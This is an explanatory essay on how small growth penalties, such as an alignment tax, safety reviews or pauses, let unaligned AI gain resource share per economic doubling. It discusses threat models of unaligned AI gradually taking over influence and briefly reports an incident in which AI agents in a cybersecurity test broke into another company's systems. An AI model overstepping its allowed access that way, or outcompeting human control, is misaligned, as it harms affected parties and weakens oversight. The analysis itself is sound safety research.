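# Measuring the loss of resource share in economic doublings instead of years

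## Why a small difference in growth matters to the future of human influence

When two groups compete for resources and reinvest what they gain, a small but lasting difference in their growth rates changes the share of the total that each ends up with. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. The first grows by about 8% a year and doubles its wealth every nine years, while the second grows by about 7.2% a year and doubles every ten. After 90 years, the first has doubled ten times and has 1,024 times its starting wealth. The second has doubled nine times and has 512 times its starting wealth, so it is much richer than before but has only half as much as the first.

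If the same history ran twelve times faster, one group's wealth would double every nine months and the other's every ten. The second group would fall to half its rival's wealth in seven and a half years. Its relative decline would be twelve times as fast per year as before, but the same per doubling of the faster group's wealth. The choice of unit matters for AI because AI could speed up growth a great deal, and AI that serves people's purposes could turn out to grow a little more slowly than AI that doesn't. If both happen, any forecast of how much influence people lose depends on whether the loss occurs at a fixed rate per year or per doubling.

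### Doublings and shares

A growth rate is the proportional increase in a quantity per unit of time. A doubling is a twofold increase, however long it takes. For example, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, when it reached $74 trillion (in 1990 dollars, adjusted for purchasing power), according to *Modeling the human trajectory*, a study of long-run growth by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

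A group's share is its fraction of all resources, and its relative share is its resources divided by its rival's. In the example, the slower group's share falls from 50% to 33%, and its relative share falls from 1 to 0.5. Relative share is the more convenient measure here because a given growth gap over a given number of doublings always cuts it by the same factor, whatever its starting value. The loss in percentage points depends on the starting share. For a group that owns 99% of all resources, the same halving cuts its relative share from 99 to 49.5 but lowers its share by only one percentage point, to about 98%.

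### Aligned AI and what it costs

Aligned AI tries to do what its users want, while unaligned AI pursues other goals. In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on the website Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes this distinction in economic terms. He calls a system safe if it applies its efforts as its users would want, and in particular if the users keep effective control of most of the money or influence it acquires. He calls a system efficient if it is as cheap and effective as anything else current technology could build for the same task. He argues that building AI that is both safe and efficient would deal with the most serious concerns about AI risk, however badly society coordinates.

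If they can't, users have to trade safety against efficiency, and Christiano sees several reasons why some would give up safety. They may want higher returns for themselves. They may like the goals that the unsafe system pursues, or accept a subsidy from someone who likes those goals.

The extra cost or lost performance of an aligned system is usually called the alignment tax. LessWrong's entry *Alignment tax* describes a worst case in which aligning a system destroys all of its performance, and an expected case between that and no tax. The entry credits Christiano with two ways of dealing with the tax: getting companies and governments to pay it, or doing research to reduce it.

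In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, distinguished the performance an aligned model loses from the expense of developing it and the delay before anyone can deploy it. He proposed measuring lost performance by the extra computation the aligned model needs to match its unaligned counterpart. If it has to produce two answers and keep the better one to do so, the tax is 100%. Leike thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can switch easily.

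The tax can also be negative. Leike reports that human evaluators preferred answers from a small version of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, to answers from a GPT-3 model that was more than a hundred times larger but lacked that training. Customers like a model that tries to help them. But this evidence comes from an early generation of language models and concerns a kind of alignment that people can check by reading the output. Leike expected the techniques of the time to stop working once models did tasks that humans struggle to evaluate, and the InstructGPT results don't measure the tax on that harder kind of alignment.

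### The strategy-stealing assumption

Suppose that humans control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. One might hope that humans would then get about 99% of the long-run future. This hope depends on an assumption that Paul Christiano described in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (16 September 2019): for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous strategy to capture a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later what to use it for. For example, if an AI planned to gather resources and fill the galaxy with some particular object, humans could copy the plan for gathering resources and leave out the object.

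The argument behind the 99% comes from Jessica Taylor's theorem in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In her setting, every player chooses an action, and the players then divide a fixed total. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they swap payoffs and nothing else changes. An unknown fact about the world may determine which actions have high payoffs.

If 99 humans and one unaligned AI are playing, and each human independently chooses an action with the same probabilities as the AI, then by symmetry every player has the same expected payoff. The AI can therefore expect one hundredth of the total, and the humans can expect the other 99 hundredths. The humans don't need to know the unknown fact, and because each acts independently, they don't need to be better coordinated than the AI.

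They do need to know the AI's strategy and be able to carry it out from where they stand. Taylor saw the second requirement as a major problem, since the best way to gather resources depends on things like location, and it isn't obvious how to adapt another agent's policy to one's own circumstances. The guarantee also applies only to majorities. Taylor constructs a symmetric game in which the payoff goes to whoever picks the action that most players picked, so any majority can take almost everything. A group that has fallen below half is therefore not guaranteed any share.

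Commenting on Christiano's post, Wei Dai thought the word "assumption" was misleading, because Christiano seemed to be proposing that people work to make the statement true. Christiano answered that he meant an assumption for the sake of argument, used to show that a given alignment scheme would turn out all right if strategy stealing holds. Dai also doubted that people could steal strategies too subtle for them to understand, particularly if their AI defers to their short-term preferences. Christiano replied that the AI would know whatever unaligned AIs know about which resources are useful, and that it would serve the user's broad preference to acquire influence and leave the user in control of it. This answers the objection only if someone can build such an AI without giving up much performance, which means the alignment tax must be small.

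### What a lasting gap does to the symmetry

Suppose the unaligned AI follows an ordinary strategy of building data centers and factories, selling what they produce, and reinvesting the profits. Humans can copy every step. But if the aligned AI that runs their factories earns a 10% lower return, the same actions bring humans a smaller payoff. The game is then no longer symmetric, so Taylor's proof does not apply.

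The human share of resources falls slowly at first. If human resources grow at a rate 10% lower than the AI's, they double nine times while the AI's double ten times, which halves the ratio of human to AI resources. A ratio of 99 to 1 falls to 49.5 to 1 after ten AI doublings and to about 25 to 1 after twenty, when humans still hold 96% of the total. After about 66 AI doublings the two sides are level, and from then on humans hold less than half.

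A lower growth rate reduces a party's share of resources further with every doubling, whereas a one-off disadvantage reduces it only once. Some people care less about the distant future than an unaligned AI might, and Christiano allowed that this could give such an AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Dai objected that even a single loss of this kind could mean losing much of the future's value. He may well be right, but the loss would at least stop growing. A late start could also be a one-off disadvantage. The Arbital proposition *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* is that a careful project would need at least 50% more time than a reckless one, or two years more, whichever is less. If the careful project's AI then grew as fast as the other, its relative loss from starting late would stay the same.

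Christiano described this mechanism earlier, in his Arbital essay. If unsafe systems are much more efficient than safe ones, resources invested in them compound faster, and the original human population's share of influence gradually shrinks, though people might keep getting richer.

Christiano also considered an extreme case, in which an unsafe system has a tenfold advantage in productivity. In today's world, it would multiply its proportional influence by somewhere between 30 and 1,000 in a decade. He gives one figure for a comparison with average economic growth and the other for a comparison with the return on other investments. Ten times 3.5% a year, compounded continuously, is a factor of about 33 over ten years, and ten times 7% is a factor of about 1,100. The advantage is tenfold in both cases, but the range is wide because a decade contains twice as many doublings at 7% as at 3.5%.

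The aligned side might not grow more slowly, and people have some influence over whether it does. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an aligned AI that spends part of its resources on serving humans and a self-directed AI that spends everything on making more of itself. That difference alone would favor the self-directed kind. But copies that share weights and infrastructure can all fail together, and alignment acts as insurance if humans preferentially restore the AI lineages that have helped them. Lineages that mix the two behaviors can then outgrow purely self-directed ones in the long run. This advantage depends on humans telling the two kinds of behavior apart, and it fades as AI systems learn to recover without human help.

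*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) reaches a similar condition through a different argument. Where AI variants that keep more resources spread faster, alignment lasts only while someone reliably sanctions the misaligned variants, for instance when developers retire them or customers stop using them. Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures how large the growth gap between real systems would be, but they give reasons to think a gap would open if nobody prevented it.

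### History counted in doublings

Christiano observed in a blog post, *Hyperbolic growth*, that if we measure time in economic doublings instead of calendar years, about half of history falls in the rapid accelerations around the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Those periods make up only a small fraction of calendar time.

The post lists how long each doubling of world output took from the year 0 onward, using estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong. The first took 1,000 years, the second took about 600, and the third ended in 1765. The next six took roughly 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years, the last ending in 1995. So six of the nine doublings happened in the final 230 years, which are less than an eighth of the period. The early figures are very rough, and Christiano told a commenter that he didn't know how DeLong had produced them.

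He read the series as a long acceleration that will probably resume, and he sketched a future in which doubling times shrink from decades to months. Others are less sure that there is a single trend. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* says the series could equally be seen as separate phases, before farming, after farming and after the Industrial Revolution, each with its own typical pace. The clock works on either reading because it only counts doublings and doesn't predict when the next one will come.

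Suppose two groups had started out equal in the year 0, one doubling on the dates in Christiano's list and the other always growing 10% more slowly. The slower group would have had 81% as much as the faster one by 1765 and 54% as much by 1995. Most of the loss would have come after 1765, even though the proportional difference in growth rates never changed.

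## How a growth penalty turns into lost share

A group whose growth rate is 10% lower than its rival's falls one doubling behind for every ten the rival completes, and each missed doubling halves its share relative to the rival's. The same calculation works for any gap in growth rates and any amount of growth.

### Deriving the rule

Let g(t) be the faster group's growth rate at time t, which can change from year to year. The slower group grows at (1 − ε)g(t), where the growth penalty ε is the constant fraction by which its growth rate falls short of the faster group's. A 10% penalty means ε = 0.1.

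1. Add up g(t) over the whole period. Because growth compounds, the faster group's resources multiply by e (about 2.718) raised to the power of this sum. The result is the group's growth factor, G, which is its final size divided by its starting size.
2. The slower group's growth rates add up to (1 − ε) times the same sum, so its resources multiply by G^(1−ε).
3. Relative share is the slower group's resources divided by the faster group's, so it multiplies by G^(1−ε) / G, which equals G^(−ε).
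4. If the faster group doubles D times, then G = 2^D, and relative share multiplies by 2^(−εD).

The product εD is the number of doublings by which the slower group has fallen behind.

The loss doesn't depend on how long the period lasts. Suppose the faster group doubles five times in a century, once every 20 years, and then five more times in five years. With a 10% penalty, the slower group falls half a doubling behind during the century and another half during the next five years. Its relative share drops to 71% of its original value by the end of the century and to 50% five years later. The proportional loss is the same in both periods because the faster group grows 32-fold in each.

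Biologists use the same mathematics to compare the growth of different parts of a body. *Stochastic Ontogenetic Allometry* traces the formula to a 1924 paper by J. S. Huxley, who proposed that the size of one part is proportional to a power of the size of another. The exponent is the ratio of their growth rates, as the review *Anthropometric Equations to Determine Maximum Height in Adults ≥ 60 Years* explains. If an organ always grows 10% more slowly than the whole body, it grows about 12-fold while the body grows 16-fold, whether this takes weeks or decades.

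### What the rule assumes

The two groups' growth rates have to rise and fall in proportion, so if a new technology triples the faster group's rate, it must triple the slower group's as well. This condition might fail if each group's growth rate depended on its own size, since the larger group could then gain share for reasons unrelated to the penalty.

The penalty also has to stay constant. If it changes, one can still add up the missed doublings. A group that faces a 20% penalty for ten of its rival's doublings and no penalty for the next forty ends up two doublings behind, with a quarter of its original relative share. But calendar time can matter again if the penalty depends on the speed of growth, as it does when a group loses a fixed percentage of its resources every year.

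The model also leaves out transfers and conflict, so each group grows only by reinvesting what it has. If the growth penalty is zero, the groups' relative shares never change. This matches Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption.

The formula is less convincing for an economic slump. If g(t) is negative, the formula implies that the slower-growing group shrinks more slowly than its rival and regains some relative share. But an aligned AI that earns 10% less than its competitors in good years has no obvious reason to lose 10% less in bad ones. The formula therefore suits long periods of growth better than individual booms and busts.

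The derivation leaves out luck, which also affects real growth. In the model by Lo and Zhao, random shocks hit competing types of AI, and types that behave differently suffer different losses. The logarithm of the ratio between two types still drifts at a rate equal to the difference in their average growth rates. This drift grows in proportion to the number of generations, while the typical effect of luck grows only in proportion to the square root of that number. After 100 generations, the drift is 100 times as large as after one, but the typical effect of luck is only about ten times as large. A lucky group with a small penalty could therefore stay ahead for a while, but luck matters less as growth continues.

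### How much survives

The table shows the fraction of its original relative share that the slower group keeps.

| Growth penalty (ε) | After 10 doublings of the faster group | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.933 | 0.707 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 0.707 | 0.177 | 0.031 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| 50% | 0.031 | 0.00000003 | 0.0000000000000009 |

A 50% penalty over ten doublings, a 10% penalty over fifty and a 5% penalty over a hundred all leave the slower group five doublings behind, with a relative share of 0.031, or one thirty-second. Halving the penalty therefore has the same effect on relative share as halving the number of doublings.

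The loss compounds, so doubling the penalty squares the fraction of relative share that the slower group keeps. After 50 doublings, the group keeps 18% of its relative share with a 5% penalty, and 18% of 18%, or about 3%, with a 10% penalty.

To find the slower group's share of all resources, divide its relative share by one plus its relative share. For a group that starts with 99 times its rival's resources, the results are:

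| Growth penalty (ε) | Share after 10 doublings of the faster group | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 98.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| 5% | 98.6% | 94.6% | 75.6% |
| 10% | 98.0% | 75.6% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 75.6% | 0.0003% | almost zero |

When the slower group starts with a large lead, its loss of share is hard to notice for a long time. With a 10% penalty, it takes about 35 of its rival's doublings to fall from 99% of all resources to 90%, 32 more to fall to 50%, and another 32 to fall to 10%. Its share drops by only 0.07 percentage points in the first doubling, but by about 1.7 points per doubling near 50%. The penalty is the same throughout, and the ratio of the group's resources to its rival's falls by the same proportion with each doubling.

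This makes share a poor early warning. Comparing the two groups' growth rates directly would make the problem easier to notice, although a small difference could be hard to tell from luck over a short period.

The slower group's starting lead determines how many doublings it can fall behind before the two groups have equal shares. A lead of 99 to 1 is about 6.63 doublings. At a 10% growth penalty, the slower group loses that lead after the faster group has doubled about 66 times. At 5%, it takes about 133 doublings.

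### Whose growth to count

The formula uses the faster group's growth. Applying it to the slower group's growth would underestimate the loss, because the slower group takes longer to complete each doubling and the faster group keeps growing in the meantime.

If the faster group grows by a factor of G, the slower group grows by a factor of H = G^(1−ε), and its share relative to the faster group is multiplied by H^(−ε/(1−ε)). With a 10% penalty, the exponent is about −0.111 when applied to the slower group's growth, compared with −0.1 when applied to the faster group's. The slower group therefore has 46% of its original relative share after ten of its own doublings, compared with 50% after ten doublings of the faster group.

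Whether we count the slower group's doublings or its rival's makes little difference for small penalties, but the difference grows quickly as the penalty rises. With a 50% penalty, the exponent is −1, so the slower group loses half its relative share every time it doubles. It has about 0.1% of its original relative share after ten of its own doublings, compared with about 3% after ten of its rival's.

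Economic statistics usually describe the whole economy. Its growth rate is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by their shares of resources. If the slower group owns 99% of everything and has a 10% penalty, the economy at first grows at about 90% of the faster group's rate. When the two groups own equal shares, it grows at 95% of that rate. It approaches the full rate as the faster group comes to own almost everything.

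The next table counts the doublings in the 99-to-1 case with a 10% penalty.

| Slower group's share | Doublings of the faster group | Doublings of the whole economy | Doublings of the slower group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 98.0% | 10 | 9.0 | 9 |
| 50% | 66.3 | 60.7 | 59.7 |
| 8.8% | 100 | 93.5 | 90 |

The two groups therefore reach parity after the faster group has doubled about 66 times but the whole economy has doubled only about 61 times. Until then, the economy grows at close to the slower group's rate because the slower group owns most of it.

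Confusing the two measures can noticeably change a forecast. If someone expects 61 more doublings of world output but enters that number in the formula as the faster group's doublings, they will calculate that the slower group ends with about 60% of all resources, when the correct answer is 50%. When a group starts with most of the world's resources, a forecast of world growth better approximates that group's own growth, at least until its share has fallen a long way.

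### The same measurement in bacteria

Biologists routinely measure the growth of two competitors over the same period. The best-known case is Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment, which began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. *The stagnation paradox* reports that the experiment had run for 73,500 generations when the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted it.

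Every day, researchers move one hundredth of each population into a flask of fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply until they run out of food. Growing back a hundredfold takes about 6.64 doublings. Because the researchers can freeze samples and revive them later, they can make a population compete against its own ancestors.

*A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli* (Wiser and Lenski, 2015) describes how such a competition works. The researchers thaw samples of both strains, grow them separately overnight in a rich broth, and give each a day to adjust to the medium of the main experiment. They then mix equal volumes in one flask, and spread a small sample on a plate immediately and another after 24 hours. A genetic marker that doesn't affect growth in the flask makes one strain's colonies red and the other's white, so the researchers can count each strain in both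 samples.

Relative fitness is the logarithm of one strain's growth factor divided by the logarithm of the other's. This equals the ratio of their numbers of doublings, so a relative fitness of 0.9 means a growth penalty of 10%.

If the fitter strain grows a hundredfold in a day, a rival with this penalty grows 63-fold, so the ratio of the rival to the fitter strain falls to 100^(−0.1), or 0.63, of its starting value. More precisely, the whole mixture grows a hundredfold, so the fitter strain must grow somewhat more. From an equal start, it grows about 124-fold and the ratio falls to 0.62. The daily dilution doesn't change the ratio, because it removes the same fraction of each strain.

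A strain that started with 99% of the flask and had a 10% growth penalty would fall to parity after 61 doublings of the whole population, the same number as for the slower group in the economic example. That would take the bacteria a little over nine days, if the penalty stayed constant and no important new mutations appeared. An economy that doubled every 20 years would take about 1,200 years.

Wiser and Lenski tested samples from one of the twelve populations at 15 points over 50,000 generations. Its fitness relative to the ancestor rose from 1 to about 1.8, which gives the ancestor a growth penalty of about 44%. While the evolved strain grows a hundredfold, the ancestor's relative share falls to about 13% of its starting value. Small counting errors matter more when so few ancestral cells remain, and the measurements became less precise as the strains diverged.

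To deal with this problem, the researchers tried giving the ancestor four fifths of the starting volume instead of half. They also tried replacing it with a strain from generation 5,000, whose fitness was closer to that of the later samples, and then rescaling the results. Neither method improved precision or significantly changed the estimated fitness at any of the 15 points. The stable estimates are some evidence that a strain's penalty didn't depend much on how common it was, which the formula requires. But the tests covered only a modest range of starting mixtures in one simple environment, and they provide little evidence about economies in which size could bring lasting advantages.

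A strain's fitness in competition can also differ from how well it grows alone. *The stagnation paradox* reports that the evolved populations produced fewer cells than their ancestor when grown in separate flasks, and links this to the evolved cells being larger. Similarly, two AI systems might earn similar returns in separate markets, yet one might do much worse when both compete for the same customers and computer chips. A penalty calculated from their separate growth rates would then be wrong.

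### Loss per doubling and loss per year

How quickly one competitor replaces another, per unit of time, depends on the difference between their growth rates, not the ratio. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, criticized biologists for using the ratio to measure this speed. A group growing at 72% a year against a rival's 80% loses relative share ten times as fast as one growing at 7.2% against 8%, even though the ratio is 0.9 in both cases.

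To compare organisms with different lifespans, Chevin recommended multiplying the difference in growth rates by the length of a generation. For cells that reproduce by dividing, a generation is one doubling, so selection per generation is the relative difference in growth rates multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Biologists who leave out this factor overestimate selection per generation by about 44%.

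A 10% growth penalty lowers the logarithm of a group's relative share by about 0.069 each time the faster group doubles. The slower group therefore loses about 6.7% of its relative share per doubling, not 10%.

Lo and Zhao calculate a similar loss for aligned AI, but they count cycles of training and deployment. If serving people uses 5% of an aligned system's resources, failures are rare, and humans give the system no special help, its abundance relative to a self-directed system falls by 5% per cycle. After 50 cycles, about 8% of the original ratio remains.

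A 5% growth penalty would leave 18% after 50 doublings, more than twice as much. The two percentages measure different things. Suppose the self-directed system's population doubles every cycle, as in one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, while the aligned system's multiplies by 1.9. After one cycle, the aligned system has 5% fewer copies, but it has added 10% fewer new ones, 90 for every 100 its rival added. It completes about 0.926 doublings in the time its rival completes one, so its growth penalty is 7.4%.

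A fixed percentage reduction in copies per cycle produces a constant growth penalty only if the number of doublings per cycle stays the same. If the self-directed system quadrupled every cycle, a 5% reduction in copies would be a 3.7% growth penalty. An estimate of the reduction due to alignment therefore has to specify whether it applies to output, copies per cycle or the growth rate. Using any of these as ε without converting it could give a misleading forecast.

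### A tenfold advantage over a decade

Christiano estimated on Arbital that a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply the relative influence of unsafe AI by 30 to 1,000 in a decade. His estimate shows how much the underlying growth rate matters. He gave neither the rates nor a formula, so anyone checking his figures has to supply both.

If all the extra output is reinvested and makes the unsafe resources grow ten times as fast, everyone else has a growth penalty of 90%. If the rest of the economy grows by 4% a year, it multiplies by 1.48 in a decade, which is 0.57 doublings. The unsafe resources go through ten times as many doublings, 5.7, and grow about 50-fold. Their share relative to everyone else's therefore rises 34-fold (50 / 1.48), close to Christiano's lower figure.

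At 8% a year, other resources multiply by 2.16 in a decade. The unsafe resources complete 11.1 doublings and grow 2,200-fold, a relative gain of about 1,020. Rates of about 4% and 8% therefore reproduce his range, and they are plausible values for the two things he compares against, economic growth and investment returns. He may have had other rates in mind, since 3.5% and 7% fit about as well if growth compounds continuously and one doesn't divide by everyone else's growth.

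Actual world growth gives a similar lower figure. Coefficient Giving estimates that world output doubled in the 19 years to 2019, or grew about 3.7% a year. Growth ten times as fast would have produced a 27-fold relative gain in a decade.

The upper figure depends more on how one reads the tenfold advantage. The calculation above gives the unsafe resources ten times as many doublings. If they instead earned 80% a year, compounded annually, while other investments earned 8%, their relative gain over a decade would be about 165-fold. With returns of 40% and 4%, it would be about 20-fold. Christiano's conclusion that a small unsafe investment could quickly become a major influence holds on either reading, but the figure of 1,000 requires ten times as many doublings.

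Christiano's factors also can't apply to every starting share, since no group can own more than 100% of all resources. If unsafe AI started with 0.01%, a 1,000-fold gain in relative share would bring it to about 9% after the decade. If it started with 1%, the same gain would bring it to about 91%, and the 34-fold gain would bring it to 26%.

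## Which costs add up per doubling and which per year

A company that wants safe AI might pay for extra research, get less work out of each chip, wait for people to check a new model, or stop training for two weeks. These costs are rarely percentage reductions in the growth rate. One can convert each into missed doublings, but the number often depends on how fast the economy is growing.

The table compares five costs over 44 doublings of the faster group, one estimate of how much growth is left before physical limits. T is the faster group's doubling time, so D doublings take DT. The last two columns show the fraction of its original relative share that the slower group keeps.

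| Cost to the slower group | Fraction kept | 20-year doublings | 30-day doublings |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Growth rate always 1% lower (ε) | 2^(−εD) | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 1% of resources lost every year (c) | e^(−cDT) | 0.00015 | 0.96 |
| 1% less output from the same capital (τ), with 5% annual depreciation (d) | 2^(−εD), where ε = τ(1 + d/g) | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Ten-day review in every doubling (L) | 2^(−εD), where ε = L/(T + L) | 0.96 | 0.0005 |
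| A single two-week pause (L) | 2^(−L/T) | 0.999 | 0.72 |

### A percentage of growth or a percentage of wealth

Suppose a company always spends 1% of its profits on safety work that earns nothing and reinvests the rest, while its rivals reinvest everything. It grows 99% as fast as they do, so over the whole period it falls 0.44 of a doubling behind and keeps 74% of its relative share, however fast growth is.

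The total loss from a fixed annual cost depends on how long each doubling takes. Suppose people who rely on aligned AI sell 1% of their assets every year to live on, and unaligned AI has no such expense. If each doubling takes 20 years, 44 doublings take 880 years, and the people keep 0.015% of their original relative share. If each doubling takes a month, 44 doublings take less than four years, and they keep 96%.

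Dividing the annual cost by the faster group's growth rate gives the equivalent growth penalty. A loss of 1% a year is a 29% penalty in an economy that doubles every 20 years, but only a 0.12% penalty in one that doubles every month.

Consumption could count as a cost per year or per doubling. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an analysis of how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work, uses a standard model of saving. If an economy would grow at rate r by reinvesting everything, people in the model choose to grow at (r − ρ)/η, where ρ is their impatience in percent per year and η is how strongly they prefer to spread consumption evenly over time. Impatience takes a fixed amount off annual growth, so it matters less when growth is fast. Dividing by η lowers growth by the same fraction at any speed.

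In the results, consumption lowers growth from 45% to 23% a year if machines run for as many hours as they do today, and from 95% to 57% if they run around the clock. Compared with an AI that reinvested everything, people would therefore have a growth penalty of 49% in the slower economy and 40% in the faster one. Faster growth reduces the penalty slightly, but the part that comes from η would remain however fast the economy grew.

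### Lost efficiency and depreciation

An aligned AI might get 1% less output from the same factories and chips, for example because it spends some of its computing time checking its own work. This would lower its growth rate by more than 1%, because part of what any group produces goes to replacing things that wear out.

Let s be the share of output that a group reinvests, A its yearly output per unit of capital, and d the fraction of its capital that wears out each year. The group's growth rate is g = sA − d. If aligned AI lowers A by a fraction τ, investment per unit of capital falls by τsA, but d stays the same. Growth therefore falls by τsA, which equals τ(g + d). Dividing this by g gives a growth penalty of ε = τ(1 + d/g).

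An economy that grows by 3% a year and loses 5% of its capital to depreciation has to invest 8% of its capital each year. A 1% cut in efficiency lowers this investment to 7.92%, so growth falls from 3% to 2.92%, a penalty of 2.7% of growth. At 100% growth and the same depreciation, the cut lowers growth by 1.05 points, a penalty of 1.05%.

Larger cuts in efficiency can stop growth altogether. A group that was 37.5% less efficient would only just replace its worn-out capital in the slower economy, but would still grow by about 61% a year in the faster one.

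This advantage of fast growth depends on capital wearing out at the same annual rate however fast the economy grows. *The AI Industrial Explosion* follows official US data in making this assumption, but notes that it suits buildings and pipelines, which mostly decay with time, better than machines with moving parts, which mostly decay with use. If an economy grew faster only because its machines ran for longer, and they wore out in proportion, then d would rise in step with g and the penalty would stay the same. Faster technical progress could have a similar effect by making chips obsolete sooner.

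Physical wear probably wouldn't change the result much at very high growth rates. When machines run around the clock except for realistic downtime and labor is free, growth in the analysis is 85% a year, or about 2.5 percentage points less if depreciation rises with output. So d is still small compared with g. But the calculation assumes no technical progress, so it doesn't show how much obsolescence would add.

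### Reviews that take a fixed number of days

Suppose a group has to stop for L days in every doubling while people check the AI that will run its next round of factories. If its rival doubles in T days, the group takes T + L days. It therefore grows at T/(T + L) times its rival's rate, a growth penalty of L/(T + L).

A ten-day review in every doubling slows a group's growth by 0.14% when doublings take 20 years and by 25% when they take 30 days. By the time the rest of the economy had doubled 44 times at the faster pace, the group would be 11 doublings behind, with about one two-thousandth of its original relative share. A safety procedure that barely slows growth in today's economy could therefore cause a group to lose nearly all of its relative share in a much faster one, even if the procedure itself doesn't change.

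The penalty is smaller if some growth continues during the review. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates growth of 79% a year, a doubling every ten and a half months, if people can use new capital immediately. A three-month wait for new buildings lowers this to 73%, and a three-month wait for both buildings and equipment lowers it to 66%. If only one group had to wait, it would grow about 8% more slowly in the first case and 16% more slowly in the second. If it stopped all growth for three months in each doubling, it would grow 22% more slowly.

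The penalty also depends on who carries out the review. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which AI does most of the checking. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system finds worrying behavior. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm; otherwise, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If AI reviewers speed up as much as the rest of the economy, L shrinks in proportion to T and the penalty stays constant. Human steps are harder to speed up, so they would become a larger part of the penalty.

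### A single pause

In the same August announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some reinforcement-learning training, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The two-week pause applied to its latest models intended for deployment. It followed an incident in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems.

If a group stopped growing for two weeks while its rival kept growing, the group would lose a fraction of its relative share once. That fraction would be 0.13% if the rival doubled every 20 years, 2.6% if it doubled every year, 28% if it doubled every 30 days, and 50% if it doubled every two weeks.

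These doubling times are hypothetical, and no measured economic doubling time applies to OpenAI's pause. The company stopped only part of its training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls, and that the company held back a large training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. Staff and chips can also do other useful work while one kind of training is on hold. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused great cost and delay to its research, but it gave no total.

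Anthropic reported in its IPO prospectus that it had similarly delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

If pauses become routine, their growth penalty depends on whether they happen per year or per doubling. A group that stops for two weeks every calendar year spends 3.8% of its time not growing, so its growth penalty is 3.8% at any pace. If it instead stops for two weeks in every doubling, the penalty rises as doublings get shorter, as it does for a group with a fixed review.

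The share lost to a single pause can also keep rising if growth is accelerating. The formula applies when the group resumes at its rival's current growth rate. If the group instead goes through each stage of the acceleration two weeks late, its relative share is always 2^(−L/T), where T is the rival's latest doubling time. The two-week lag would lower that share by 0.13% at first and by a total of 28% by the time doublings took 30 days.

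Safety work could create a lag like this. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike recalls that aligning GPT-3 took OpenAI about nine months, and that reusing data and code later cut this to three. A developer that builds its next model while aligning the current one could stay about three months behind. If it has to finish aligning the current model before it starts building the next, it loses another three months with each model.

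### One-time and recurring disadvantages

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build advanced AI, contrasts the usual view of safety testing as a fixed cost or temporary delay with an alignment tax that slows development itself. But the same behavior can often have either effect, depending on whether the group does it once or repeatedly.

Christiano gives an example in which an unaligned AI devotes all its resources to influencing the long-run future, while humans devote only a tenth of theirs. If the AI starts with 1% of all resources, he thought it might end up with about 10% of the influence. The exact figure is 9.2%, because the AI devotes 1% of all resources to the long-run future and humans devote 9.9%.

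If humans set aside nine tenths of their wealth once and then reinvest everything they earn on the rest, they fall 3.3 doublings behind immediately and no further, however long growth lasts. Christiano suggested that a majority might recover some of this loss, for instance by taxing savers.

If humans reinvest only a tenth of what they produce each year, their disadvantage recurs. Ignoring depreciation, their growth penalty is 90%. After ten of the AI's doublings, they are nine doublings behind and hold 16% of the total, compared with 91% in the one-time case. Depreciation makes this much worse when growth is slow. If the AI grows by 3% a year and 5% of capital wears out each year, humans replace less than a fifth of their capital that wears out, and their wealth shrinks.

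Christiano expected people's short-term wishes to be mostly compatible with gathering resources, though he wasn't confident. People may be able to do both, but if they habitually consumed most of their income, they would lose a much larger share of resources than his example suggests.

Leike points out that an alignment method that worked for models of any size would be a one-time expense. If each generation of models needs new work, the expense recurs, and it could grow if the loss of performance compounds across generations. According to AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness*, training AI to have human values would probably do well on performance and fairly well on cost but take longer to get right. If so, most of the disadvantage would come at the start.

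The wording of a commitment can also determine whether its cost keeps pace with growth. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab whose computing power doubles every six months. The lab gives 5% of that power to safety research, so the amount for safety doubles too. Gan describes OpenAI's 2023 pledge as 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. If the company's total grew fourfold, the whole pledge would equal only 5% of the new total.

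### What real safety measures cost

Most of the evidence concerns a model's performance at one moment and is of little use for estimating its owner's growth. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that fine-tuned a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples. The set that improved safety more also damaged the model's general abilities more. According to the survey, newer methods reduced such losses, but a slight loss remained.

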